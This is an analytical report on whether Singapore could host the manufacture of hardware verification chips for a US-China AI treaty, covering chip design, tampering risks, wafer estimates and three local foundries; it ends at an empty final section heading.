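# Singapore as a host for making AI treaty verification chips

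## What a treaty chip is and what its host must do

Governments that sign an agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) will want to check whether the other signatories keep to it, which arms controllers call verification. Most proposals for verifying AI agreements rely on hardware, because the largest AI models need thousands of specialised processors, which are much harder to hide than software. Several research groups now want to place small, separate chips beside those processors to do the checking. This report uses "treaty chip" to mean a chip that is made to check compliance with an international AI agreement and that all parties must be able to trust.

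Treaty chips have to be made in some country, and the plant that makes them falls under that country's law. The country is the host state. The plant, or a fenced-off production line within it, is the treaty fab ("fab" is the industry's word for a chip plant). Singapore is a candidate host state because it already makes chips and does a great deal of business with both the United States and China.

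As of late 2026, Washington and Beijing have no agreement that would call for such chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a full draft of one, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, but conceded that the political will for it did not exist. The two governments have long quarrelled over chips. American restrictions on sales date from October 2022, and *5G CATS* (2026), a technical proposal against chip smuggling, describes an arrest as recent as 1 October 2026.

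### What the chip does

Suppose the two powers agree to limit the size of AI training runs. The draft by Scher and colleagues bans any run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and requires monitoring of runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. A company in one of the countries then declares that its data centre does no training and only runs an existing model to answer customers' questions. Foreign inspectors can enter the data centre and count the processors, but the processors look the same whether or not they are training a model.

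A treaty chip sits on the cable between a server and the rest of the network. As data pass, the chip computes a hash, a short string of characters that works as a fingerprint. Any change to the data changes the string, and nobody can work back from the string to the data. The chip signs each fingerprint with a secret key stored inside it, so anyone with the matching public key can confirm which chip produced the fingerprint and that nobody has altered it since. Inspectors receive the signed fingerprints but not the data, which stay with the company.

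Later the inspectors pick some fingerprints at random and demand the data they were made from. The company feeds those data into a sealed computer, which fingerprints them again and repeats the declared computation. A mismatch may only mean a fault, but it calls for an explanation. To pass, a company that had secretly trained a large model would need innocent-looking data that match the fingerprints already on file, and it has no practical way to produce such data if the hash function is sound.

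*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, calls this kind of device a network tap. It also describes a cruder sensor that logs power draw or temperature, which inspectors use to estimate how much computing took place and whether the declared work accounts for it. Other designs can restrict how AI chips are used as well as record it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes a "guarantee processor" that shares a tamper-resistant case with the AI chip and can block operations that break the agreed rules. Such a processor could do more for a treaty, but it is also more dangerous, because anyone who secretly controlled it could switch off a rival's computers.

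Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features in existing AI processors would hold up against a determined state. Manufacturers give up security for speed, and a flaw in the silicon is usually permanent. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million Nvidia H100 processors at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Still, it would be neater to build the checking into the processor itself, and the security features some processors already have might serve.

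Manufacturing is another reason for a separate chip, but explaining it requires a few terms. A fab makes chips on wafers, silicon discs that each carry many copies of a chip, and its capacity is stated in wafers per month. Many fabs belong to foundries, companies that manufacture chips designed by others. A node is a generation of manufacturing process, named by a length in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer processes. The length is only a label, and Intel's "22-nanometre" process, for example, spaces transistor gates 90 nanometres apart, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Using Targeted Industrial Policy to Address National Security Implications of Chinese Chips*. That paper classes chips made at 28 nanometres or larger as "legacy", while "mature node" here means 22 nanometres or larger.

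The process node matters because it determines whether anyone can check a finished chip. A leading AI processor has tens of billions of transistors spread over dozens of layers, and Harack, Trager and colleagues write in *Verification for International AI Governance* that they know of no way to image one without destroying it. Even a state that took dozens of them apart could not be certain about the rest, because no known method proves that two such chips are identical. Laboratories can, however, reliably image simple single-layer chips made with much older processes. A sensor or network tap seldom needs the speed of a leading node, so a treaty chip can use an older process that makes it much easier to check.

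### Why neither side would accept the other's chip

If a plant under American control made every treaty chip, Chinese inspectors reading reports from data centres in Virginia could not be sure that the chips there had fingerprinted the data actually sent over the cable. Chinese officials would also worry that the same chips in their own data centres might leak secrets or fail on command. The Americans would have the same worries about a plant under Chinese control. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), an early proposal for processors that log their own use, warned that a state might corrupt the supply chain to disable or fake the logs undetected. Baker and colleagues discuss the opposite fear, that the monitoring device itself hides functions for espionage or sabotage.

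Governments already voice such suspicions about ordinary commercial chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a processor designed for the Chinese market. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), the regulator cited claims by American experts that the chips could reveal a user's location or be shut down remotely. Nvidia denied the allegation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Taking on the World's Factory* warns that China could build defects or vulnerabilities into the hardware it exports.

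Neither case involves a proven backdoor, but that hardly matters for a treaty, because an accused manufacturer cannot conclusively clear itself. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* cites an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a chip by altering its dopants, the impurities that give silicon its electrical properties. They added no circuitry and left the layout unchanged, and the change would have been hard to find even with an electron microscope.

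The parties could therefore have the chips made in a third country, where neither side's police or courts have authority over the plant and both sides can send inspectors on equal terms. CSIS expects a similar preference in the commercial market, where buyers uneasy about American tracking features may turn to French, German, Dutch or Israeli suppliers that seem more neutral. A treaty would need much more than the appearance of neutrality, though. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* finds hardware checks attractive where it is hard to find a third party whom everyone trusts to carry out audits. This is a problem for any would-be host, because parties that trust no third party to audit may not trust one to make the chips either.

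The best reply is that the parties need to trust a manufacturer less than an auditor. They can watch a factory work and test what it makes, but they can't make an auditor forget any secrets it may have seen. How strong this reply is depends on what one fears the factory or its host might do.

### Stoppage and tampering

Stoppage is interference that visibly halts the production or shipment of treaty chips. A government might order the plant's owner to stop work, hold a shipment at the port, or cut off spare parts. *Taking on the World's Factory* describes a hypothetical large-scale case in which China threatens a chip embargo to keep other countries out of a war over Taiwan.

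The usual legal instrument is the export control, a limit on what firms may send abroad. States can agree on such limits at the UN or in a multilateral regime, or one state can impose them unilaterally. A country can also apply extraterritorial controls to goods made or moved abroad, usually because its technology went into them. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system and keeps the Entity List of foreign parties to which exports need a licence. A US decision could therefore cut off supplies to a plant in Singapore even if the plant obeyed every Singaporean law.

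Tampering means secretly altering treaty chips to favour one party, and the host government may know nothing about it. An intelligence agency might recruit an engineer or interfere with a machine. This is hard to do. A person with manufacturing experience told Baker and colleagues that, by default, many people in the company would notice a change to a chip's mask, the plate that carries its pattern, and the change would need several layers of approval.

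The number of altered chips an attacker needs depends on the aim. Hiding a forbidden training run takes many altered chips, according to Aarne and Petrie, whereas smuggling a powerful model out of a monitored data centre may take only one. Random tests on finished chips will probably catch a bad batch but miss a single bad chip.

Stoppage and tampering call for different remedies. Inspectors at a treaty fab can report a stoppage but cannot end it. That falls mainly to the host government, which has to keep the plant open and the shipments moving under pressure from somebody powerful. Catching a corrupted engineer falls mainly to inspectors, and the government's willingness to resist pressure is not much help. So doubts about whether Singapore would resist pressure are not automatically reasons to distrust its chips. The two problems do overlap, because a host that gives in easily might also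 let a partner's agents into the plant or send the inspectors home. A stockpile of finished chips would soften a stoppage whether or not the host resisted.

### What published proposals recommend

The published proposals cover how to make verification hardware in more detail than where to make it. Baker and colleagues want a single design for all parties, as simple as possible and open to inspection, and they want the monitored side to oversee manufacture and assembly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests a register of key production facilities, continuous monitoring of fabs and mutual evaluation of chip designs. Harack and colleagues come closest to proposing a treaty fab. They suggest that the parties could cooperate to produce separate verification hardware in "trailing-node" (mature) fabs, but they list verifiable cooperative production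 among the problems that still need research.

Aarne and Petrie give the most detail on who should be in charge. An international body would oversee production, with staff or monitors from the member states, and each major bloc would keep a representative on site. Somebody other than the manufacturer would test the chips. They also describe an arrangement without a neutral manufacturer, in which each bloc makes its own chip to a common specification, both chips process everything, and the device locks if their outputs differ. The duplication might raise the cost of the security hardware from 5 to 10 per cent of the cost of the AI chip, which they think is tolerable. The component that compares the two outputs would still need an enclosure that both sides trust, perhaps several nested enclosures from different blocs.

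In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, urges the field to give up on processors that two rival states both trust. He considers processors that only one side trusts more practical than an internationally trusted supply chain. Researchers in nuclear arms control tried for three decades to build mutually trusted electronics, he writes, and failed at anything beyond extremely minimal custom chips. In his scheme, the inspecting side installs devices that contain its own domestic chips. Glass fibre splitters, which contain no electronics, copy everything those devices send out, so the data centre's owner can confirm that only the agreed fingerprints leave the building. To examine the underlying data, each side runs its own computer in a sealed room, and no verdict leaves until the two computers' results match.

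If he is right, the two great powers may not need a treaty fab. This is the most serious objection to the idea, but it has some gaps. The scheme is a working draft that invites correction, and it leaves the secure installation of the equipment for later. It also assumes that each party has trustworthy chips of its own, which is true of the United States and China but not of most other countries that might join. And the nuclear record does allow for very simple chips, which might include a treaty chip that only logs a power reading. A tap on a fast optical cable is probably too complex because, as he points out, even the receiver that turns light into bits contains a sophisticated processor. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that expert estimates for hardware verification between states range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility.

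The literature discusses where chips are made mostly out of concern that chip-making will spread. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments should keep the supply chain concentrated and, at a minimum, let manufacturing equipment go only to jurisdictions likely to comply with a future verification regime. If Anyone Builds It's *AI Chip Production Monitoring*, a commentary on a draft treaty article, recommends stricter limits on equipment than on chips, because a country might join the treaty, build up an AI chip industry and then withdraw. A mature-node line in Singapore would raise little of this concern, since it could not make leading AI processors.

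None of these proposals names Singapore when discussing who should make verification hardware. *5G CATS* does mention the country, but as a transit point in alleged smuggling of AI processors to China. The case for Singapore as host is therefore an inference from evidence about the country, not based on a published plan.

### Four tests for a host

A host state has to pass four tests, and they apply to any candidate.

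1. **A capable plant.** The country needs a fab that runs a suitable mature process and has room for the order. That order may be large: one device for every AI processor in the world's data centres would mean millions of them.
2. **No single foreign off-switch.** No one foreign government should be able to halt the plant, whether through its owner or through the machines, software and materials that it buys. A plant can stand on neutral ground and still fail here.
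3. **Even enforcement of agreed rules.** The host has to apply the treaty's rules to every party alike. Enforcing another country's unilateral export controls is a different thing. A state that policed only Washington's list would look to Beijing like an American deputy, and a state that policed nothing would be useless to both.
4. **The ability to refuse a powerful partner.** Sooner or later one party may ask the host to delay a shipment or bar an inspector, and the host must be able to decline and bear the cost.

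A state hedges when it keeps useful ties with rival powers so that it does not depend wholly on either. Such a state has reasons to want to be the host, and some protection against pressure from one side. But much of the skill in hedging is avoiding ever having to refuse a powerful partner outright, and a host might have to publicly refuse one over a shipment of chips.

A country without a suitable plant cannot be the host, however good its diplomacy, at least until somebody builds one. The other three tests are matters of degree, and the parties could make up for some weakness in them through the terms they set for the plant.

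## Specifying the chip and counting the wafers

To order chips from a foundry, the treaty parties need a chip design, a manufacturing process and a number of wafers. A treaty is unlikely to state these, so an assessor has to work them out from its clauses about what countries may do with their AI hardware.

Two clauses in the draft by Scher and colleagues are good exercises in specifying a chip. The first says that where inspectors cannot otherwise rule out prohibited use of some hardware, the owner must power it off, and inspectors or an approved device must keep confirming that it stays off. A chip for that job reads a power sensor, timestamps and signs the reading, and stores it until somebody collects it. The second allows limits on the bandwidth between AI chips, to help distinguish training from running a finished model. Policing such a limit is much harder, because the chip has to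 sit on the cable and handle all the traffic that passes through it.

### What the chip has to do

Petrie and Aarne (2025) give the longest published list of functions in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. Their guarantee processor needs general-purpose logic, a reliable clock, a random number generator and storage for secrets. It has to sign certificates, ideally with a method that a quantum computer could not break, and it must not leak its keys through small variations in timing or power draw. It should accept new software only after all the agreed parties have approved it.

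Each chip also needs an identity that nobody can copy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers an ordinary serial number inadequate and suggests a private key or a physical unclonable function (a circuit that derives a key from tiny variations in its manufacture). It estimates that chip identity would take one to three years, and that chips that destroy themselves when somebody breaks in would take one to five.

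Petrie and Aarne think that existing security processors, such as the cryptographic modules in ordinary computers, could meet at least a minimal version of the list. Protection against tampering depends more on the case than on the silicon. They argue that if the treaty only needs a truthful record of past use, a case that shows whether someone has opened it is enough, and it probably needs no battery. A promise about future use requires a case that disables the processor when someone opens it.

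| Function | Can a mature node do it? |
|---|---|
| Storing keys, signing, keeping time, making random numbers | Yes |
| Logging power draw or temperature | Yes |
| Erasing keys when a sensor detects entry | Yes, with sensors in the case |
| Fingerprinting traffic on a deliberately slow link | Probably |
| Fingerprinting traffic at full data-centre speed | The hashing, yes; the receiver, probably not |
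| Repeating a sample of the AI processor's arithmetic | Yes, but slowly and on a much larger chip |
| Running on the AI processor's own silicon | No |

Fingerprinting network traffic at full speed looks feasible on a mature node. Petrie and Aarne report that modern network controllers handle up to 800 gigabits, or 100 gigabytes, a second. SHA-256, a standard hash function, processes 64 bytes in 64 steps, so a simple circuit that does one step per clock tick processes one byte per tick. At 500 million ticks a second, a plausible speed for a mature node, that is half a gigabyte a second. Two hundred such circuits, working in parallel on separate slices of the data, would keep up with the controller and still fit on a small chip.

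The harder part is still the receiver that brings data onto the chip. The taps that Baker and colleagues sketch log only random samples, which saves hashing and storage, but the receiver still has to run at full speed to catch them. The parties could buy a commercial receiver and put the treaty chip behind it, but the treaty chip would fingerprint whatever the receiver passed on, so anyone who controlled the receiver could feed it false data. A cap on bandwidth would help, because the chip would only have to match the speed of the slower link. Connections between individual AI chips are even harder to tap. Baker and colleagues put their bandwidth in terabytes a second and call tapping them very difficult.

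Repeating the AI processor's arithmetic is also demanding. Petrie and Aarne would like a guarantee processor that can double-check one of the 192 computing blocks on an Nvidia Blackwell chip. Blackwell has 208 billion transistors, and 1/192 of them is about 1.1 billion. At the density Nvidia achieved on a 28-nanometre process in 2015, these would cover roughly 80 mm², and they would run more slowly than the original. By this rough estimate, adding that one requirement could turn a small chip into a fairly big one.

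The last choice is where to put the checking hardware. Circuits on the AI processor's own silicon are the hardest to bypass, but the processor's manufacturer has to make them on its leading process. Petrie and Aarne estimate that processors with built-in checks would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace the rest in frontier AI work. An older plant could make a separate chip, to go either inside the processor's package or on a plug-in card. The card would also fit servers already in use, but it may sit off the main data path, where an attacker can more easily feed it false readings.

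All this favours a simple separate chip that records and signs, with any heavy recomputation done elsewhere. Harack and colleagues divide the work similarly, with narrow-purpose devices in the data centres and a mutually verified data centre for confidential calculations. A mature-node plant could make many of the narrow-purpose devices but not the processors for the mutually verified data centre.

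### Which process to choose

Inspectors can check a chip by stripping it one layer at a time, photographing each layer with an electron microscope and comparing the pictures with the design. Petrie and Aarne recommend publishing the design for this reason. If the microscope records ten million pixels a second, photographing one layer of a 25 mm² chip takes about seven hours at 10 nanometres per pixel but 26 minutes at 40. Features four times as wide can be photographed with pixels four times as wide, so they need a sixteenth as many. A 100 mm² chip takes four times as long, which gives inspectors their own reason to want a small chip.

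Transistors made on an older process switch more slowly, use more energy for the same work and take up more room. This matters little for a chip that signs a few records a second. Even at five watts, it would use less than 0.4 per cent as much power as Nvidia's B300, which Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, lists at 1,400 watts. But these drawbacks could rule out the oldest processes for a chip that repeats arithmetic or monitors a fast link.

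A sensible assessor would start with the oldest manufacturing process that can produce the chip and move to a newer one only if some function requires it. For signing and logging, a process older than 22 or 28 nanometres may well be enough.

Another way to make inspection easier is to use field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose logic the user configures after manufacture. Petrie and Aarne point out that the regular structure of FPGAs may make physical irregularities easier to spot. A saboteur at the factory also cannot know in advance which part of the chip will do what. But an FPGA needs many times the area for the same logic, which would increase the size of the order.

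### Memory, packaging and testing

The chip must keep its key when the power fails, so it needs some non-volatile memory. Foundries can build rewritable non-volatile memory into a logic chip, but this takes extra layers and process steps, and a plant may offer it on one process but not another. An assessor who requires rewritable memory may therefore rule out some plants unnecessarily.

One way around it is to use tiny fuses, which the chip can blow once and never restore, to hold a key or a software version number that only goes up. The version number stops an attacker from reinstalling old software with a known flaw. An unclonable function can instead regenerate the key at each start, though Petrie and Aarne warn that this may take seconds, which could be too slow to respond to some attacks without separate sensors. The logs can go on an ordinary memory chip from another supplier, provided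 the treaty chip signs and numbers every entry. An outsider could still destroy those logs, but could not forge them or remove an entry from the middle without detection.

The fab makes wafers, which still have to be tested, cut into chips, packaged and tested again. Other companies often do this work, sometimes in other countries. If the treaty chip shares a package with an AI processor, final assembly has to happen where that processor is assembled, which may be far from Singapore.

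Testing comes at the end of production and matters for security because the chip first powers up then and normally receives its secret key. If a machine at the test site writes the key into the chip, the staff could keep a copy and forge that chip's records for as long as it is in use. It is safer for the chip to generate its own key pair and release only the public key. Test engineers also need access to the chip's internal state, and the last step of the test has to disable that access permanently.

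Using a separate test site is acceptable, since Aarne and Petrie want independent testing, with chips randomly assigned to different sites and shipped in tamper-evident packaging. But if supervision ended when the chips left the fab, it would miss the moment when the keys are easiest to steal.

### Chips per wafer

A common approximation for the number of whole chips on a round wafer is

N = πr²/A − 2πr/√(2A)

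where r is the wafer's radius and A is the area of one chip. The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of a chip. The second removes the incomplete chips around the edge, by dividing the wafer's circumference by the diagonal of a square chip. The formula ignores the narrow gaps left for the saw, so it is slightly generous.

This estimate assumes a 25 mm² chip, five millimetres on a side, which is a reasonable size for signing and logging. Dividing the area of a 300 mm wafer by the area of the chip gives 2,827, and subtracting 133 for chips lost at the edge leaves about 2,690. If 90 per cent of them work, each wafer yields about 2,425 good chips, so 20 million chips need roughly 8,250 wafers.

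The same wafer holds 640 chips of 100 mm², which is about the right size for a chip that also repeats some arithmetic. Defects fall more or less at random, so a chip with four times the area has four times as many defects on average. If 90 per cent of the small chips work, only about 66 per cent (0.9 to the fourth power) of the large ones will, which gives 420 good chips per wafer rather than the 576 expected at a 90 per cent yield. Many older plants use 200 mm wafers, which hold about 1,050 good chips of the smaller size.

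### How many chips

Twenty million is close to the estimated number of AI processors sold since the start of 2022. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates, generated in January 2026, add up to about 20.7 million, with the last quarter of 2025 incomplete. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the estimates count processors delivered, which may not yet be running, and do not subtract those that have since retired. They cover only Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Most of the individual estimates have ranges spanning a factor of two.

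The total also needs updating. The five companies sold about 2.7 million processors in the third quarter of 2025. If sales merely stayed at that level for the next four quarters, the total would have passed 30 million by the end of September 2026.

Each processor needs a treaty chip however powerful it is, so the assumption of flat sales concerns the number of processors sold, which has grown much more slowly than their computing power. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by Josh You, finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, but much of that growth comes from better processors. The number sold rose by only about 20 per cent between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025. Shipments of Google's processors also grew little over the following year. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, also by Josh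 You, puts Broadcom's shipments of them at roughly 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, which is 65 per cent more than in the previous quarter but hardly more than the 780,000 in Epoch AI's earlier estimate for the third quarter of 2025.

An assessor should not use the figure of more than 15 million "H100-equivalents" in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* to count wafers, because it measures computing power rather than the number of chips. A single B300 counts as about 2.5 H100s.

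| Treaty chip | Good chips per wafer | Wafers for 20.7 million | Wafers for 30 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mm², 300 mm wafer, 90% yield | 2,425 | 8,500 | 12,400 |
| 25 mm², 200 mm wafer, 90% yield | 1,050 | 19,700 | 28,500 |
| 100 mm², 300 mm wafer, 90% yield | 576 | 35,900 | 52,100 |
| 100 mm², 300 mm wafer, 66% yield | 420 | 49,300 | 71,400 |

These figures assume one treaty chip per AI processor. Baker and colleagues also consider one tap per server, which would cut the order to an eighth if each server holds eight processors. Petrie and Aarne suggest fitting several guarantee processors from different manufacturers and, with three of them, letting the majority decide. That would triple the number of treaty chips worldwide but leave Singapore's order unchanged, because Singapore would supply only one of the three. Spares and samples for inspectors add a little to each total.

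### A small order for a large plant

A big commercial fab processes tens of thousands of wafers a month. At 40,000 a month, the 12,400 wafers for the small chip would take up a little over nine days of output, and the worst case in the table less than two months. So capacity is unlikely to be the obstacle to a treaty fab, as long as the plant has the right process.

The income would matter little to the plant's owner. At an assumed $3,000 a wafer, the initial order of 12,400 wafers would bring in about $37 million, with smaller orders later as companies install new processors. By comparison, Epoch AI values the B300s that Nvidia sold in a single quarter of 2025 at $23 billion. The owner would have to admit foreign inspectors and perhaps, as Aarne and Petrie propose, lock machines to a single design, so they could not be used for other customers in the meantime. It would also risk a dispute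 with a government whose companies buy its chips or sell it equipment.

The parties could pay well above the market price. Petrie and Aarne guess that the burden becomes significant once the hardware adds more than 1 or 2 per cent to costs. One per cent of the price of a cheap AI processor, such as Amazon's $4,000 Trainium2, is $40, or $1.2 billion across 30 million devices. That money would also have to cover cases, packaging, testing and inspection. A share of it might interest a foundry, but probably not one that stood to lose its largest customers or its supply of spare parts.

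## Choosing among Singapore's chip plants

Singapore has many chip plants, but few could take an order for verification chips. Yamada (2026), in *Singapore is now a key player in the global chip industry*, counts 25 fabs there, along with 12 plants that package and test chips for other companies. The country accounts for about a tenth of the world's chips and a fifth of its chipmaking equipment. The industry contributes close to 6 per cent of gross domestic product and employs more than 35,000 people.

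Much of Singapore's chip output is of no use to a treaty. Micron, an American company that makes its own memory chips, is investing $24 billion over a decade in a new Singapore plant, according to the Economic Development Board (EDB), the state agency that courts foreign investors. The treaty parties instead need a foundry, which makes chips to its customers' designs. Three in Singapore are large enough to consider: GlobalFoundries, UMC and VSMC.

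### How Singapore lost its own foundry

Singapore's chip industry began with packaging in 1968, when the American company National Semiconductor opened a plant in River Valley Road to assemble and test chips. The first wafer fab followed in 1984, when the Italian company SGS built one in Ang Mo Kio. Chartered Semiconductor, a foundry backed by the Singaporean state, was founded in 1987, the same year as Taiwan's TSMC, now the world's largest foundry. Yamada writes that Singapore had 13 fabs by 2000.

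Chartered never caught up with TSMC and often lost money. In 2009 Temasek, the state investment company that owned about 62 per cent of Chartered, agreed to sell its stake to an Abu Dhabi government fund, which paid about $1.8 billion for the whole company. The fund merged Chartered into GlobalFoundries, which it had just set up with the American chip designer AMD to run AMD's factories. If Temasek had kept Chartered, the treaty parties would have an obvious candidate to make the chips.

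No large foundry in Singapore is locally owned today. Even Advanced Micro Foundry, a small specialist that came out of a public research institute, was sold to GlobalFoundries in 2025. The government still has some influence as a landlord and a source of grants. GlobalFoundries received $315 million in government grants in 2025, mostly from Singapore and the United States, according to iTiger's summary of the company's accounts, *GF FY 2025 income tax expense falls to USD 23 million (75%)*. The government can attach conditions to its grants, but it cannot appoint a foundry's managers or order them to take a customer they don't want.

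### GlobalFoundries

GlobalFoundries still runs Chartered's old site in Woodlands, in northern Singapore. Its 300 mm plant there has historically offered processes from about 130 down to 40 nanometres, while older lines use 200 mm wafers. The company makes its 22-nanometre chips in Dresden.

When GlobalFoundries opened an extension in 2023, it put the site's eventual maximum output at about 1.5 million wafers a year, or 125,000 a month. GlobalFoundries reported that the whole company, which also has plants in Germany and the United States, shipped 619,000 wafers in the last quarter of 2025, or about 206,000 a month.

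GlobalFoundries' plants ran at 86 per cent of capacity on average in 2025. If its Singapore site matched that average, it had at most 17,500 wafers a month to spare, and that spare capacity has probably shrunk since. "Right now, the whole industry is in short supply," chief executive Tim Breen said in October 2026, as quoted in *GlobalFoundries to run two Japan-funded fabs as US stake rises to 7%* (Dina, 2026).

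GlobalFoundries' nationality is hard to determine. The company is incorporated in the Cayman Islands, has its head office in Malta, New York, and is listed on Nasdaq. Its annual report for 2025, *Form 20-F*, names Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state investment company, as the majority shareholder, with "substantial control". gfs-research's *financials summary*, an unofficial digest for investors, gives Mubadala 450.4 million of about 555.8 million shares, or 81 per cent.

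The figure of 81 per cent for Mubadala's stake in GlobalFoundries is out of date. The company bought back $400 million of its own shares in the first half of 2026, and its *Form 6-K* (2026) shows 548.8 million shares outstanding at the end of June. The US government has also become a shareholder. Its stake will rise from 3 to 7 per cent under an agreement of October 2026, Dina reports. Even if all the government's shares were new, they would dilute an 81 per cent holding only to about 75 per cent. Abu Dhabi still controls the company unless Mubadala has sold a great deal of stock.

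A 7 per cent stake would not give Washington control of GlobalFoundries, but Beijing would certainly notice it. The shares go to the Commerce Department, which also runs American export controls through BIS. According to Design And Reuse's *GlobalFoundries selected to operate two new semiconductor fabs in New York*, a reprint of the company's announcement, the department agreed in the same month to redirect $955 million of an existing subsidy towards newer technologies at the company's plants in New York and Vermont. GlobalFoundries also supplies the Pentagon, which in 2023 gave it a ten-year contract worth up to $3.1 billion for chips from its American plants. The company presents itself as a pillar of American chip sovereignty, and Li (2026), in *GlobalFoundries 2Q analysis 2/2*, considers this partly true.

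Apple and Japan's Renesas are early customers for GlobalFoundries' new fabs in New York, and TSMC has signed a five-year, $2 billion deal for American capacity, according to Taipei Times' *GlobalFoundries rallies after US$2bn TSMC deal* (2026). In *GlobalFoundries expands Singapore role as it targets physical AI hardware wave*, Hsiao (2026) describes the company's Singapore site as a core hub for chips that go into robots and autonomous machines, and reports plans to invest in more capacity there.

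GlobalFoundries is a strong candidate on technical grounds. In 2013 Infineon, a German company that makes chips for passports and bank cards, chose it to produce 40-nanometre microcontrollers for cars and security products, with production to begin in Singapore. A simple treaty chip would be similar to a microcontroller, which is a small computer on one chip, usually with rewritable memory.

### UMC

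United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC) is Taiwan's second-largest foundry. Its Singapore site, in Pasir Ris, is the only one of the three with a 22-nanometre process. UMC runs that process in a new building next to its older fab. It opened the building in April 2025 and expected it to raise the site's capacity to more than a million wafers a year, or about 83,000 a month.

The site does not yet produce 83,000 wafers a month. MT Newswires' *United Microelectronics Launches Singapore Fab Facility* (2025) reports that UMC planned to spend up to $5 billion on the first phase of the expansion, which would produce 30,000 wafers a month at full capacity. In 2026 UMC's finance chief, Chitung Liu, put Singapore's output at 12,000 to 13,000 wafers a month, rising to 18,000, according to Focus Taiwan. Liu almost certainly meant the new phase, since the older fab must account for most of the 83,000.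 If so, the building has room for another 12,000 wafers a month beyond the announced increase, and some of that space could hold treaty equipment.

Even so, UMC is expanding again. In July 2026 its board approved more cleanroom space for the next phase of its Singapore plant and raised the year's capital budget to $2 billion, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan's UMC raises 2026 capex, expands Singapore and Taiwan fabs* (2026). The new space is for silicon photonics, chips that carry data as light, which UMC began to mass-produce in Singapore that month, according to Focus Taiwan's *UMC starts mass production of silicon photonics wafers in Singapore* (2026). For a network tap, a photonics line might supply the part of an optical receiver that detects the light, though not the sophisticated processor behind it.

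UMC's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was 17 per cent higher than a year earlier, and the company planned to raise some prices in the second half, partly because expansion in Singapore was expensive. Both suggest that its existing lines are busy. Its 22-nanometre business is growing especially fast, and revenue from it rose 31 per cent in the last quarter of 2025, according to UMC. A treaty order on that process would compete with orders from customers who are designing new products for it.

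No shareholder controls UMC, whose shares are widely held and trade in Taipei and New York. Its management, however, is Taiwanese. According to a company profile (UMC 2026), its head office is in Hsinchu, and most of its 12 fabs and its core research are in Taiwan. The Singapore plant therefore depends on engineers and process knowledge from Taiwan, which Beijing claims.

UMC has useful ties to both the United States and China. It is developing a 12-nanometre process with Intel, and Chen (2026) reports steady progress in *UMC, Intel advance 12nm process collab with no next-gen plans*. It also has plants in the Chinese cities of Xiamen and Suzhou. UMC grew out of a Taiwanese government research institute in 1980, but it has no business comparable to GlobalFoundries' work for the Pentagon. A merger with GlobalFoundries could change this. The press reported in 2025 that GlobalFoundries was exploring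 one, but UMC denied that any merger was under way, and the two were still separate in October 2026. The treaty parties would want a contract they could end if UMC changes hands.

UMC's customers are mostly chip designers, such as Taiwan's MediaTek and Realtek, but it also makes chips for other manufacturers. In 2023 Infineon signed a long-term agreement with UMC for 40-nanometre car microcontrollers with built-in rewritable memory, made at the Singapore site. All UMC's fabs hold an automotive quality certificate, so staff are used to recording what happens to each batch. These records are useful for catching accidents, but a saboteur with the right access could falsify them, and making car chips is not quite the same as making security chips.

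### VSMC

VisionPower Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (VSMC) opened its first fab, in Tampines, on 28 September 2026. Oh (2026), in *VSMC opens US$7.8 billion chip fab in Singapore*, reports that the plant will offer processes from 130 to 40 nanometres and reach about 44,000 wafers a month by 2029. It has started risk production (making early wafers before the process is fully proven), and volume production should begin in the first quarter of 2027. The company put the yield of its first sample batch above 99 per cent, which is encouraging but limited evidence because it covers only one batch of one product.

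The plant will mainly make power-management chips, analogue chips, mixed-signal chips (which combine analogue and digital circuits) and interposers (slabs of silicon that connect several chips inside a package). A treaty chip that reads a sensor and signs the result would fit the mixed-signal process well. The announced technologies do not include rewritable memory, so the chip's designers might have to rely on fuses or an unclonable function.

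Getting capacity at VSMC's plant would be difficult. Chen (2026) reports in *VSMC Singapore fab fully booked as VIS weighs Fab 2* that customers have already booked the whole plant and that VSMC has begun a preliminary evaluation of a second fab. The company's owners are also its customers. Vanguard International Semiconductor (VIS), a Taiwanese foundry, holds 60 per cent and sells capacity to chip designers. NXP, a Dutch chipmaker that mainly supplies car and industrial companies, holds 40 per cent and needs wafers for its own products. Both would be reluctant to give up capacity for an order worth a few tens of millions of dollars.

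VSMC is a Singaporean company, but VIS runs it from Hsinchu. In 2024, TSMC was VIS's largest shareholder, with over a quarter of the shares, and Taiwan's National Development Fund, a government body, held about a sixth. TSMC also licenses its processes to VSMC. Ho (2026) reports in *Exclusive Interview* that TSMC turned down Singapore's invitation to build its own fab there but has strongly backed VSMC's. NXP has its head office in Eindhoven, though its shares trade on Nasdaq and much of its business came from Freescale, a Texan company.

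VSMC has no defence business comparable to GlobalFoundries'. NXP is one of the leading suppliers of chips for passports and bank cards, but VSMC's plant is only just starting up and lacks that experience itself. NXP's engineers could help to design a treaty chip and set up secure handling at the plant. They would also be well placed to tamper with the chip, so inspectors would have to watch them as closely as everyone else.

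### Comparing the three

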